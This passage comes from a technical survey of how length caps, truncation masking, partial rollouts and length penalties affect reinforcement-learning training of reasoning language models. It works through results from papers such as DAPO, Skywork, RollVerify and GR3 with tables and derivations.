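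They attribute unstable training more to noise from long responses than to unfair rewards. The update from each response is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses produce noisier updates. When they sampled 128 responses to one math question, the updates from longer responses deviated further from the average. Responses that reach the length cap are the longest, and their updates can outweigh the others. If they are right, masking these responses may stabilize training by removing the noisiest part of each batch, which would also explain the stability reported in *DAPO*.

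Their remedy is to weight each response in inverse proportion to its length, so a 3,000-token response gets a third of the weight of a 1,000-token one. Cut-off responses still count as failures but carry less weight, so in effect the method lies somewhere between counting them fully and masking them. With this weighting the model reached 91.3% accuracy, ahead of all three *DAPO* versions. The paper calls the method unbiased, which assumes that a response's expected update doesn't depend on its length. That can't be quite true when every response at the cap scores 0.

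Masking can also leave too little to learn from. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes turning on a library setting that masks truncated responses because every guide recommended it. Many of the responses were long for good reason and regularly hit the cap, so the mask discarded most of each batch. The reward stayed flat, and he couldn't tell why from the loss. Verma fixed this by raising the cap so that the long responses could finish. He advises using the mask where truncation is abnormal, and always knowing what fraction of the batch it removes.

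In Verma's account, too few responses remained in each group for their rewards to differ. This depends on whether cut-off responses are masked before or after the rewards are averaged. If six of eight responses hit the cap and the other two are correct, masking before averaging leaves two equal rewards and therefore no update. With masking after averaging, the average is 0.25, so each correct response still gets an advantage of +0.75.

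### Agents that run out of turns

Agents work in turns, running a command or code and reading the output before the next step. They can hit a limit on turns as well as on tokens. The strongest evidence for masking comes from this setting.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair faults in scientific simulation code. An episode could last 50 turns or about 65,000 tokens, and running out of either meant a reward of zero. They kept those episodes in the group average but masked them out of the update, so this is masking after the average. They compare a run of this kind with one that had no mask:

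| | No mask | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.339, rising to 0.573, then falling to 0.078 | 0.487 to 0.914 |
| Episodes cut off | 29% to 39% | 28.9% to 2.3% |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 to 327 | 1,095 to 1,165 |
| Turns per episode | 34.9 to 49.5 | 32.2 to 24.1 |

In the unmasked run, the model learned to write much shorter turns. Each turn used fewer tokens but did less work, so episodes needed more turns and hit the turn limit more often. That led to more zeros and more pressure to shorten, which Geng and colleagues describe as a self-reinforcing cycle. The Skywork runs had a single response and only one limit, so shorter text always made finishing more likely, and the same rule led to fewer cut-offs.

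The unmasked reward ended far below where it began, because shortening the turns lowered it. An update that followed the expected reward exactly would not lower it. The collapse therefore points to a failure in the learning process, and doesn't show that counting cut-off episodes as failures makes the wrong policy optimal. One likely contributor, which Geng and colleagues mention, is that their software averages over tokens, so the longest episodes influence each update most, and most of that influence is negative.

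In the masked run, cut-offs almost disappeared even though the mask never penalized them directly. The derivation predicts this when the mask is applied after the group average is computed, because a good enough finished repair is still worth more than that average. After 30 training steps with the mask, the average reward on held-out repair tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857 in one simulation code and from 0.286 to 0.571 in another. The tasks included hints giving the file, the line and the kind of edit needed. Geng and colleagues compared one run with the mask to one without and did not measure how much results vary between repeated runs, though the fall in cut-offs to 0.078 is hard to put down to chance.

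*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also masks agent runs, here from a model that analyzes data. It excludes a whole run from the update if the agent never submits an answer within its turn budget or if none of its tool calls succeeds. This is meant to keep the model from imitating its own malformed attempts early in training.

If the reward were only 0 or 1, a failed run could never have a positive advantage. But this reward also gives credit for code that executes and for inferences that follow from their premises. A run that never submits an answer can get credit for both, and might score above a finished run with faulty code and a wrong answer. The mask may therefore be preventing the model from being rewarded for not finishing, which is nearly the opposite of the problem addressed in *DAPO*. Giving credit for the other parts only once the agent has submitted an answer would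 also prevent this.

### How a cap alone shortens responses

If engineers count cut-off responses as failures, the cap works as a length penalty, even though the reward has no length term. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with three different caps, treating any response beyond the cap as incorrect. AIME is the hardest of their four benchmarks, and MATH500 is the easiest for this model.

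| Cap in training | AIME tokens | AIME accuracy | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 15,956 | 28.9% | 5,042 | 83.9% |
| 8,192 | 4,465 | 24.8% | 1,795 | 81.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,821 | 20.2% | 1,351 | 80.9% |
| 4,096 | 2,481 | 19.2% | 1,054 | 77.7% |

A cap of 8,192 tokens shortened many responses that it would never have cut off. On MATH500, only about 15% of the original responses would have exceeded the cap, yet the average length fell by nearly two thirds. On AIME, the average response length fell to a little over half the cap.

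Even an optimal policy leaves some margin below the cap when lengths are unpredictable. That may explain part of this, but it hardly explains responses of 1,800 tokens under a cap of 8,192. A more likely reason is that the same weights produce all the responses, so a general tendency to write less spreads from hard problems to easy ones.

Accuracy fell unevenly across the benchmarks. At the largest cap, average accuracy on the four benchmarks fell by only 1.6 points while average length fell by 71%. One benchmark improved slightly, but AIME fell by 4.1 points. More than 75% of the original AIME responses were longer than 8,192 tokens, so a rule that counts them all as wrong has the largest effect on the problems that most need long reasoning. At a cap of 4,096 tokens, AIME accuracy fell by a third.

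The Skywork model, with about the same cap, kept its AIME accuracy. It was several times larger, and perhaps could remove more unnecessary text from its reasoning before losing anything useful. The two projects also used different data and different rewards. Their results suggest that a tight cap can lower accuracy very little or by a fair amount, and that an engineer can find out which only by testing the trained model at the limit users will have.

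### Raising the cap in stages

Many projects now start with a low length cap and raise it during training. In theory, this avoids the conflict over which policy is best, because once the cap reaches its final value, the optimal policy depends only on that value. The earlier caps affect only the starting point for later training.

The starting point can still matter. In the example where the model can guess, work carefully or derive the result in full, training under a cap of 8,000 tokens makes full derivations rarer. If they have almost disappeared by the time the cap is raised, the model rarely tries one, so training has few to reinforce.

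He et al. tested this in the Skywork project. One run had a cap of 16,000 tokens throughout, and another had a cap of 8,000 until step 540 and 16,000 after that. In the staged run, response length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the cap went up, and it caught up with the other run within about 500 steps. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run saved roughly 100 hours over 1,000 steps. At least in this model, the short cap suppressed long reasoning only temporarily.

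Other projects use the same approach with different rules for when to raise the cap. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) gives zero reward to responses over the cap, partly to teach the model to be concise, and raises the cap in stages because complex problems need more room. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) kept a cap of 8,000 tokens for 300 steps even though many responses were cut off. Its model's responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to about 4,000. It raised the cap to 12,000 only after rewards and test scores had stopped improving, when about 10% of responses were still hitting the limit.

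*AgentMath* (2025) automatically raises a limit when more than 10% of responses hit it. The token cap went from 48,000 to 72,000 at step 120 and to 96,000 at step 280, and the limit on tool calls went from 48 to 72 and then to 96. Accuracy improved after each increase. This is consistent with the limits having held the model back, but accuracy usually improves with more training anyway. The Skywork comparison is stronger evidence because it includes a run that had the higher cap from the start.

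## Estimating what an unfinished response was worth

Several methods avoid giving every cut-off response the same score. Some estimate how the response would have ended. Others let the model finish the response later, make it answer immediately, or give it credit before the cutoff.

Suppose a response reaches 8,000 tokens. If it continued, it would reach the right answer 60% of the time, and if it had to answer immediately, it would be right 45% of the time. With correct answers at 1 and wrong ones at 0, the methods score it like this:

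| Method | Score for the unfinished response | Average score | What the method changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network | The network's estimate | 0.6, if the network is accurate | The estimate |
| Several sampled endings | The share that are correct | 0.6 | The estimate |
| Resuming later | 1 or 0, once it ends | 0.6 | The schedule |
| Forcing an answer | 1 or 0, at once | 0.45 | The task |
| Several problems per response | 0 for the unfinished problem, with credit for earlier ones | 0 | The task |

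### A value network at the cutoff

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, lets a response run to 24,000 tokens but generates it in windows of 8,000. After each window, the method updates the model on the tokens just generated, including those from unfinished responses. New prompts then replace the finished responses, and the unfinished ones continue where they stopped.

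The software therefore needs an advantage for each token before it knows how the response will end. It gets one from the estimates $V(s)$ of PPO's value network. Without discounting, each token has a residual, which is any reward it earned plus the change in estimated value:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The advantage adds up the residuals from that token to the end of the window at $l$, with less weight on later ones:

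$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \lambda^{\,l-t-1}\,\delta_{l-1}, \qquad \lambda = 0.95.$$

At the cut, the method assumes that $V(s_l) = V(s_{l-1})$, because a single token rarely changes the value much. The last token then has a residual of zero. Treating the cut as an ending with value zero would instead give that token a residual of −0.6 in a response with an estimated value of 0.6.

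That assumption affects only a small part of each window. A residual 20 tokens ahead has a weight of 36%, and one 100 tokens ahead has a weight of 0.6%, so a false zero at the cut would have distorted roughly the last hundred of 8,000 tokens. The final reward's weight falls at the same rate, so the update for any token more than about a hundred from the end of its response depends almost entirely on the network's estimates. The policy update therefore relies on bootstrapping throughout the response, not only at the cut.

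The value network learns without bootstrapping. After a response finishes, the software trains the network to predict the actual result from every prefix. At 8,000 tokens, the network therefore estimates the chance of a correct answer within 24,000 tokens, which is the right value if users will also have 24,000 tokens.

The earlier problem returns at the 24,000-token limit. A response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the paper gives no separate rule for responses that reach the limit, so an unfinished one presumably scores 0. The optimal policy is then the same as under a 24,000-token cap that gives unfinished responses 0, whatever the window length.

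A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62% on AIME 2024. It matched ordinary PPO with 20,000-token responses in 60% less time. An asynchronous method, which trains on somewhat outdated text to avoid waiting, reached 52% and took 11,200 steps to converge, compared with the first model's 6,720. Because these experiments compare whole methods, they do not show how much the estimate at the cut contributed.

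### Errors in the value network

Errors in the value network distort what the policy learns. Suppose the true value of a response stays at 0.6 while the model writes "this confirms the result", but the network raises its estimate from 0.6 to 0.8. Those tokens get a positive advantage although they improved nothing, and the model learns to write them more often. This continues until the network has trained on enough finished responses containing that phrase to correct its estimate.

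Early in training, the network also has few complete long responses to learn from, because a response of 20,000 tokens contributes nothing to its training until the third window. The software already relies on the network's estimates for long prefixes during this period. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* partly guards against this problem by leaving the newest tokens of an unfinished response out of the policy update, because their advantages may be especially noisy.

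*ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a value network to decide which responses to stop. It tracks how much less likely each sampled token was than the model's most likely token, and stops the response when this measure is high relative to the estimated value. It scores a stopped response −1, as a final failure, without estimating what would have followed. This changes the task, because the model now also gains by avoiding stops.

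With the method, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 45.3% under PPO, and used 22% fewer tokens. The software can measure the rule's mistakes by letting responses continue past the point where the rule would stop them and checking their answers. In an average batch, 2.7% of all responses would have been correct if the rule had not stopped them. The rule aimed to stop a quarter of responses, so if it met that target, about one in nine stopped responses received −1 instead of full marks.

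Li and colleagues normally train the value network for a while before they start stopping responses early. Without that delay, the AIME score fell to 44.2%, below the score for PPO with no early stopping. Stopping responses at random at the same rate gave a score of 42.4%.

### Sampling several endings

An engineer can also estimate a prefix's value without a second network, by generating several continuations and averaging their rewards. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues at NVIDIA do this for complete responses in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026). They keep the first 90% of each reasoning trace (the text before the final answer), sample eight continuations from there, and replace the original reward with the average reward of the eight.

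They aim to make rewards more reliable, not to solve the problem of length caps. A checker gives full marks to a correct guess after inconclusive reasoning, and none to good reasoning that ends in a slip. To measure this, they took responses from two 30-billion-parameter models and regenerated the endings. For short, correct responses to hard problems, the new endings were correct only about 74% of the time. Many new endings for wrong responses were correct. In both cases, the mismatch was larger for shorter responses.

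The 74% figure shows that a single correct answer is weak evidence about the reasoning before it, especially when the response is short. It does not mean that a quarter of those answers were lucky guesses. If the model has a 74% chance of success from some prefix, a correct response from that prefix will also be reproducible 74% of the time.

With this change, one of the models reached 95.4% on AIME 2026, against 91.5% with ordinary GRPO and 89.6% before training. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain over GRPO is a little more than one problem. GRPO with 128 responses per prompt instead of 16 reached only 91.9%, using eight times the usual compute per step, so more sampling alone does not explain the gain. The other model gained less, reaching 90.0% against 89.0%. Qian and colleagues always report the checkpoint with the best combined AIME scores, which somewhat inflates the results for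 all the methods.

They also varied how much of the trace to keep:

| Share of reasoning kept | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | Worse than before training | Worse than before training |
| 50% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| 75% | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| 99% | 90.0% | 90.6% |

If the software keeps none of the response, all the continuations start from the bare prompt, so their average measures only the difficulty of the problem. If it keeps 99%, the text often already contains the answer, and the estimate is nearly the same as the original reward. The number of continuations mattered less. On AIME 2026, two continuations gave 94.6%, four gave 94.0%, eight gave 95.4% and sixteen gave 95.2%.

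A short derivation, not taken from the paper, shows how the replacement affects training. If the cut position is fixed in advance, the updates for the tokens before the cut have the same average but less noise. The new reward does not depend on the tokens after the cut, so on average the update neither encourages nor discourages them. This holds only roughly for the NVIDIA method, because the 90% mark depends on where the response ended, but the method by itself would still teach the model little about how to finish.

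Qian and colleagues add a step that supplies some of this teaching. When a response has a positive advantage but a wrong final answer, they replace it with one of its correct continuations, and they report that this helps. They leave correct answers unchanged when the estimated reward is low, to discourage premature guessing.

The estimate is noisy because it averages only eight continuations. If the true value is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.17. The estimate can also be too low because the software limits each continuation to 10% of the original trace's length plus 1,000 tokens for math, or 4,000 for code. After a 20,000-token math trace, that leaves 3,000 tokens, which may not be enough for a continuation that has to correct a mistake and start again.

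Eight continuations, each a tenth as long as the trace, roughly double the computation needed to generate responses. The same technique could require much more at a length cap. If a derivation needs 2,000 tokens beyond an 8,000-token cap, eight continuations take 16,000 tokens, twice as many as the original response. Finishing it once would take 2,000 tokens and also give an unbiased score, though a nearly three times noisier one. An engineer who set the cap to save computation would have little reason to generate the other seven.

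### Resuming the response later

In *Kimi k1.5*, Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model without a value function and resumed long responses instead of restarting them. *BAPO* (2025) describes the general procedure, called partial rollout. When a response exceeds a fixed number of tokens, the software stores it and continues it in a later training step. The technique is still used, for example to train the scientific model in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026).

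A resumed response eventually receives a real score, so its value doesn't have to be estimated. Resuming is meant to change only the schedule, and any final limit on length still needs its own rule. But the model changes while a response is being written. *BAPO* notes that one response can contain text from several outdated versions of the policy. *APRIL* (2025) describes a system that starts more responses than it needs, and nearly all the leftover ones were already partly written when the next step began.

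Text generated by an earlier version of the model can bias the update unless the software fully corrects for it. The ByteDance method largely avoids this by training on each token in the step that produced it, which is possible because the value network supplies an advantage before the response ends. Without such a network, the software has to wait for the final score and then train on older text.

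Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, measured what this costs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 32,000 tokens in several ways:

| Method | AIME 2024 | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for every response to finish | 40.3% | 98.1 |
| Resume unfinished responses | 23.7% | 51.6 |
| Resume, with a reweighted update (GSPO) | 37.3% | 51.8 |
| Resume after discarding outdated text (RollVerify) | 39.8% | 57.5 |

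Plain resumption nearly halved the computation but lost more than 16 percentage points. During that run, the model's token choices became increasingly random, and its rewards and response lengths fell. A change to the schedule can therefore ruin training without changing the optimal policy.

To find the outdated text, Yao and colleagues compare each stored token's probability under the updated model, $p_{\text{new}}$, with its probability when it was written, $p_{\text{old}}$:

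$$D = \left| \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} - 1 \right|.$$

The software discards everything from the first segment whose average $D$ reaches 0.01. In the remaining text, it discards everything from the first token whose $D$ reaches 2, and the new model continues from there. Only a token that has become at least three times as likely can reach 2, because a ratio of probabilities cannot fall below 0. If the software keeps less than half of the stored text on average, it stops resuming responses and waits for each one to finish.

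Age alone was a poor way to choose which text to discard. With a smaller model, discarding responses more than one step old raised the AIME 2024 score only from 19.5% to 21.2%, compared with 29.4% for training that waited. A strict limit on the average $D$ closed this gap, but it rejected so many complete responses that training was less efficient than waiting. The method is efficient because it keeps the usable beginning of each response.

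The savings depend on the length limit. At 8,000 tokens, RollVerify reduced compute only from 16.6 to 15.1 GPU-days, while at 64,000 it reduced it from 261 to 137. Resuming is therefore most useful in runs where waiting for a few very long responses takes the most GPU time.

### Forcing an answer

The software can instead interrupt the reasoning and insert a sentence that tells the model to answer now. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, tested this on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model. They cut short reasoning traces that the model had finished, rather than responses that had hit a cap. Of the problems the model had solved with its full reasoning, it still solved over 90% with the first 75% of the reasoning, about 75% with the first 50%, and nearly 50% with the first 25%. Some answers that had been wrong with the full reasoning became right when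 it was cut.

A forced answer measures the value of stopping now, which can be much lower than the value of continuing. In the earlier example of guessing, working carefully or deriving in full, a cap of 8,000 tokens stops the 10,000-token derivation four fifths of the way through. If a forced answer preserved 90% of the derivation's successes, the derivation would earn about 0.86, slightly more than the 0.85 for careful work. If it preserved half, the derivation would earn 0.48, less than even guessing. MATH500 is an easy benchmark for this model, so a hard derivation may well lose more when interrupted.

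Whether forcing an answer changes the task in a harmful way depends on the finished product. If the product also forces an answer at the same limit, users would see that forced answer, so its score is correct. If the product allows longer responses, training favors reasoning that is easy to interrupt over reasoning that produces a useful answer only at the end. If the product never prompts the model to answer, the model may still have learned to rely on that prompt.

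Han and colleagues use forced answers in training to teach the model to stop by itself. They generate complete responses, cut them at several points, and train on both the complete and the shortened versions. Their full method also rewards brevity, but they left that reward out of one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Compared with training without forced answers, that run had slightly higher average accuracy on five math benchmarks (62.4% against 61.1%) and responses of about the same length.

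Each forced answer requires few extra tokens, since the reasoning already exists. The score can still mislead, as the NVIDIA study describes, because the model may guess correctly from reasoning that does not establish the answer.

### Several problems in one response

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put three math problems in one prompt and give the model a shared limit of 8,000 tokens to solve them in order. The accuracy part of the reward is the fraction it answers correctly. An unfinished problem counts as wrong, but the model still gets credit for correct answers before it.

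This lets the model learn even when every response to a prompt hits the cap. Suppose four responses all run out of tokens, after zero, one, two and one correct answers. Their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so their advantages are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0. If $p_c$ is the probability of exactly $c$ correct answers, a group of $S$ independent responses contains some difference in accuracy with probability

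$$1 - \sum_{c=0}^{3} p_c^{\,S}.$$

If eight responses each have a 20%, 50% and 30% chance of getting zero, one and two answers correct, the chance that they don't all get the same score is 99.6%. With a single problem that only 5% of responses solve within the cap, that chance is about a third. The method still fails when no response finishes its first answer, and an unusually long first problem can keep a response from reaching the other two.

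The shared limit also changes which strategy is best. Suppose each of the three problems allows the same choice between guessing, careful work and a full derivation. The limit leaves room for careful work on only one problem, so the best policy is to guess on the other two, for an average of 0.68. With a single problem and the same cap, the best policy would be to work carefully and earn 0.85. The batch therefore gives the model a reason to guess, which a user with one problem would not want.

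That did not visibly hurt the trained models. On nine benchmarks with one problem per prompt, average accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 68.8% to 69.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one, and responses got shorter. Some scores fell, including the larger model's score on AIME 2025, which dropped from 66.7% to 60.0%.

Compared with training on single problems with a 32,000-token limit, the method used 82.1% fewer tokens per step for the smaller model and 79.1% fewer for the larger. But Yang and colleagues did not measure how many tokens each method needs to reach the same accuracy, and they compared accuracy with the models before training rather than with the 32,000-token runs. The models may therefore learn less from each step when it uses fewer tokens.

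The method also depends on how the training software handles cut-off responses. Masking them would discard the partial credit the batch is meant to preserve. If the software instead keeps the whole response and gives every token the same advantage, two correct answers also reinforce the unfinished third attempt, whatever its quality.

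## Penalties on length

The rules described so far take effect when a response reaches the cap. Engineers often want finished responses to be shorter too, because every token takes time and computation. They therefore subtract an amount from the reward that grows with the response's length. The best strategy then depends on the size of the penalty per token and on which responses are penalized.

### A fixed price per token

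The simplest penalty subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ for every token, so a response of $\ell$ tokens earns

$$R - \lambda \ell.$$

In the earlier example, a model can guess (200 tokens, 60% correct), work carefully (6,000 tokens, 85%) or derive the result in full (10,000 tokens, 95%). Without a cap, the price alone determines which is best:

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Best strategy |
|---|---|
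| Below 0.025 | Derive in full |
| 0.025 to about 0.043 | Work carefully |
| Above about 0.043 | Guess |

Two strategies score equally when the penalty per token equals the difference in their accuracy divided by the difference in their length. Deriving in full is 10 percentage points more accurate than careful work and uses 4,000 more tokens, so the two score equally at a penalty of 0.025 per 1,000 tokens. Careful work is 25 points more accurate than guessing and uses 5,800 more tokens, so those two score equally at about 0.043 per 1,000.

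A middle strategy can also be suboptimal at every penalty. If careful work were right only 78% of the time, the best strategy would jump from deriving to guessing at a penalty of about 0.036, and the optimal length would fall from 10,000 tokens to 200. An engineer who raises the penalty in small steps may therefore see accuracy drop all at once.

Under a linear length penalty, a model that can already answer correctly should do so in as few tokens as possible. If success is uncertain, it should keep reasoning only while each additional thousand tokens raises its chance of success by more than the penalty for those tokens. If it can't solve the problem, it should stop immediately. This saves tokens on problems the model will never be able to solve, but it also ends attempts at problems it might have learned to solve with more training.

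### The graded penalty near the cap

*DAPO*, the recipe that made masking well known, also has a penalty that starts shortly before the cap. With a cap of $L$ tokens and a buffer of $B$ tokens below it, the deduction is

$$C(\ell) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le L - B, \\ \dfrac{\ell - (L - B)}{B} & \text{if } L - B < \ell \le L, \\ 1 & \text{if } \ell > L. \end{cases}$$

*DAPO* capped responses at 20,480 tokens and penalized length only in the final 4,096, so the first 16,384 tokens carried no penalty. Within that buffer, every 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by about 0.24. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones −1, a difference of 2, so an extra 1,000 tokens raised the expected reward only if they increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 12 percentage points.

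With a cap of 8,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, careful work ends halfway through the buffer and loses 0.5:

| Strategy | Correct 1, wrong 0 | Correct 1, wrong −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Work carefully | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Derive in full (cut off) | −1 | −2 |

Guessing scores higher than careful work when correct answers get 1 and wrong answers get 0, but the two tie when wrong answers get −1. An engineer who copies the length penalty's ramp but gives wrong answers 0 instead of −1 doubles the penalty relative to the difference in score between a correct and a wrong answer.

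If a model knows the answer and finishes before the buffer, it gains nothing here from a shorter response. A model that can't solve the problem also loses nothing by stopping before the buffer. Only an unsure model that needs the tokens in the buffer has to give up accuracy to avoid the penalty.

*DAPO* reports that adding the ramp raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%. *VL Norm* later found no benefit in a comparison on CountDown.

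### Charging only correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, apply the penalty only to correct answers, and compare each one with other correct answers to the same prompt:

$$R_{\text{train}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left( \dfrac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}} \right) & \text{if correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives ½ at the average length. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses, so a long answer to a hard problem is not penalized more than a short answer to an easy one.

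They prove that the penalty preserves accuracy under two assumptions. The policy must be able to set the probability of every response separately for each prompt, and every prompt must have a correct response. The best policy then always answers correctly, because a correct answer earns at least $1 - \alpha$ and a wrong one earns 0. This is the same tie-breaking condition, and it is limited in the same way, because a real model has to use strategies that may fail.

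A bound for that case is easy to derive. A strategy with accuracy $a$ beats a less accurate one with accuracy $b$, whatever their lengths, if

$$a(1 - \alpha) > b.$$

Deriving in full is therefore certain to beat careful work if $\alpha$ is below about 0.105, and certain to beat guessing if $\alpha$ is below about 0.37. Arora and Zanette tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.4.

In their experiments, training a 7-billion-parameter model with $\alpha = 0.1$ shortened its responses on MATH500 from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. With $\alpha = 0.2$, responses on AIME 2024 shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. With $\alpha = 0.4$, responses shortened very quickly and accuracy fell more. These runs lasted only 100 training steps.

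### Multiplying the reward

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, divide the reward by a number that grows with length:

$$R_{\text{train}} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\, \ell / \bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of all responses in the group. They call the method GR3 and set $\alpha$ to 0.33. An average-length response keeps about 75% of its reward.

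They object to subtracting a penalty because it rewards brevity separately from success. If every response to a prompt is wrong, a linear penalty gives the shortest one a positive advantage. Dividing the reward instead leaves a reward of 0 at 0. Penalizing only correct answers also keeps wrong answers at 0, but that rule doesn't extend to the continuous scores of a reward model, whereas division does. In their tests, a subtracted penalty shortened responses quickly and lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

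As with the multiplier in NeMo RL, the rewards must never be negative. Otherwise, a model that couldn't solve a problem would get a higher reward by writing a longer response.

The best policy under each penalty depends on what the model can do with a problem:

| Penalty | Knows the answer | Is unsure | Cannot solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Shortest correct answer | Reasons while the gain in accuracy exceeds the price | Stops at once |
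| *DAPO*'s ramp | Any correct answer that ends before the buffer | Reasons freely up to the buffer, then at a high price | Stops anywhere before the buffer |
| Correct answers only | Shortest correct answer | Weighs accuracy against length relative to other correct answers | Any length |
| GR3 | Shortest correct answer | Weighs accuracy against length relative to the whole group | Any length |

### When the comparison moves with the model

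Penalties relative to the group have no fixed training reward, because the average length changes as the model learns. The best strategy can then depend on what the model already does. Suppose nearly all responses use one strategy, with only slight variation in length. The strategy with the highest expected reward is then as follows (these figures are derived here):

| Strategy in use | Best with correct-only penalty, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Best with GR3, $\alpha = 0.33$ |
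|---|---|---|
| Guess | Derive (0.76) | Guess (0.45) |
| Work carefully | Work carefully (0.765, against 0.76 for deriving) | Work carefully (0.64) |
| Derive in full | Derive (0.855, against 0.85 for careful work) | Derive (0.714, against 0.710 for careful work) |

Under GR3, training can settle on any of the three strategies. For a model that almost always guesses, a full derivation is 50 times the average length, which reduces the derivation's reward from 0.95 to 0.05. The correct-only penalty removes at most a fifth of the reward, so there is still an incentive to stop guessing.

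Real models can also shorten their responses gradually, and a relative penalty can then keep favoring shorter responses even as accuracy falls. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns about 5% more reward than one of average length, so shortening by that much raises the reward if it reduces accuracy by less than about 5% of its current value. Once every response is shorter, the average has moved, and the same incentive applies again. Ten such steps, each reducing accuracy by 4% of its current value, would take it from 80% to 53%. The average correct answer would still lose about 0.1 to the penalty, as it did at the start, so the ten steps together would have lowered the training reward.

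*Learning When to Stop* (2025) shows that centering the length penalty doesn't remove this problem. It trained a model that reasons in internal steps instead of written text, and centered the penalty on zero within each group of responses. Only better accuracy could then raise the group's total reward, but the penalty still led the model to give up accuracy for shorter reasoning. The update depends on differences between responses, so shorter correct responses still have higher advantages than longer ones.

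The ratchet is strongest where lengths vary least. Near the average length, the correct-only penalty lowers the reward by about $\alpha/4$ per standard deviation of added length. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens if the standard deviation is 1,000 tokens, and 0.5 per 1,000 tokens if it is 100. This may help explain what Li and colleagues found after training a small model for 800 steps with Arora and Zanette's penalty. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 41% with or without the penalty, but on the easier MATH500 it was 60.5% with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 87.2% without a penalty.

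### Dividing by a small spread

In the same experiment, even $\alpha = 0.01$ left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%. The reward difference is at most 0.01, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify its effect.

Arora and Zanette explain how. Suppose every response to a prompt is correct, and the rewards are spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1. The standard deviation is then $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, and the shortest response has an advantage of

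$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73,$$

for any $\alpha$. Making the penalty weaker therefore doesn't weaken its effect on problems that the model always solves. In their test, the division made both length and accuracy fall sharply, so they left it out.

Groups with only wrong answers have the same problem if the penalty applies to them. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives the example of two wrong responses of nearly equal length. As the lengths converge, the difference in reward and the standard deviation shrink together, so the advantages stay at +1 and −1, and a difference of one token has as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The paper concludes that the advantages grow without limit, which doesn't follow from the example. It proposes applying the penalty only to correct answers, which fixes the all-wrong groups but not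 the all-correct ones. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group, and GR3 discards those in which every response has the maximum reward.

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, recorded a collapse under these conditions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model using GRPO, with the division and with Arora and Zanette's penalty at $\alpha = 0.2$. Accuracy began to fall after 40 steps:

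| | Average accuracy, five tests | Share of original tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.9% | 100% | 74.1% |
| Length penalty, before the collapse | 81.9% | 55% | 71.9% |
| Length penalty, after the collapse | 68.5% | 10% | 32.1% |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% | 74.4% |

GRPO-λ, their remedy, applies the penalty only to the 20% of prompts in each batch that the model solves most often. Accuracy then stayed stable for at least 100 steps. They attribute the improvement to letting the model become accurate before making it brief, but it could simply come from penalizing a fifth as many prompts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two. The row before the collapse also shows that stopping early would have given most of the reduction in length.

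### Correct answers with negative advantages

A length penalty can make training discourage a correct answer. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six responses, three of them correct. After the penalty, the correct ones score 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones score 0. The average is 0.255, so the longest correct answer, at 0.2, is below average, and its advantage changes from 1 to −0.17.

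*Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, derives the exact condition for a simpler penalty. Correct answers up to the median length score 1, longer correct ones score $1 - d$, and wrong ones score 0. If a fraction $p$ of the responses is correct and a fraction $q$ of those is short, the long correct answers have a negative advantage when

$$1 - d < p\,[1 - d(1 - q)].$$

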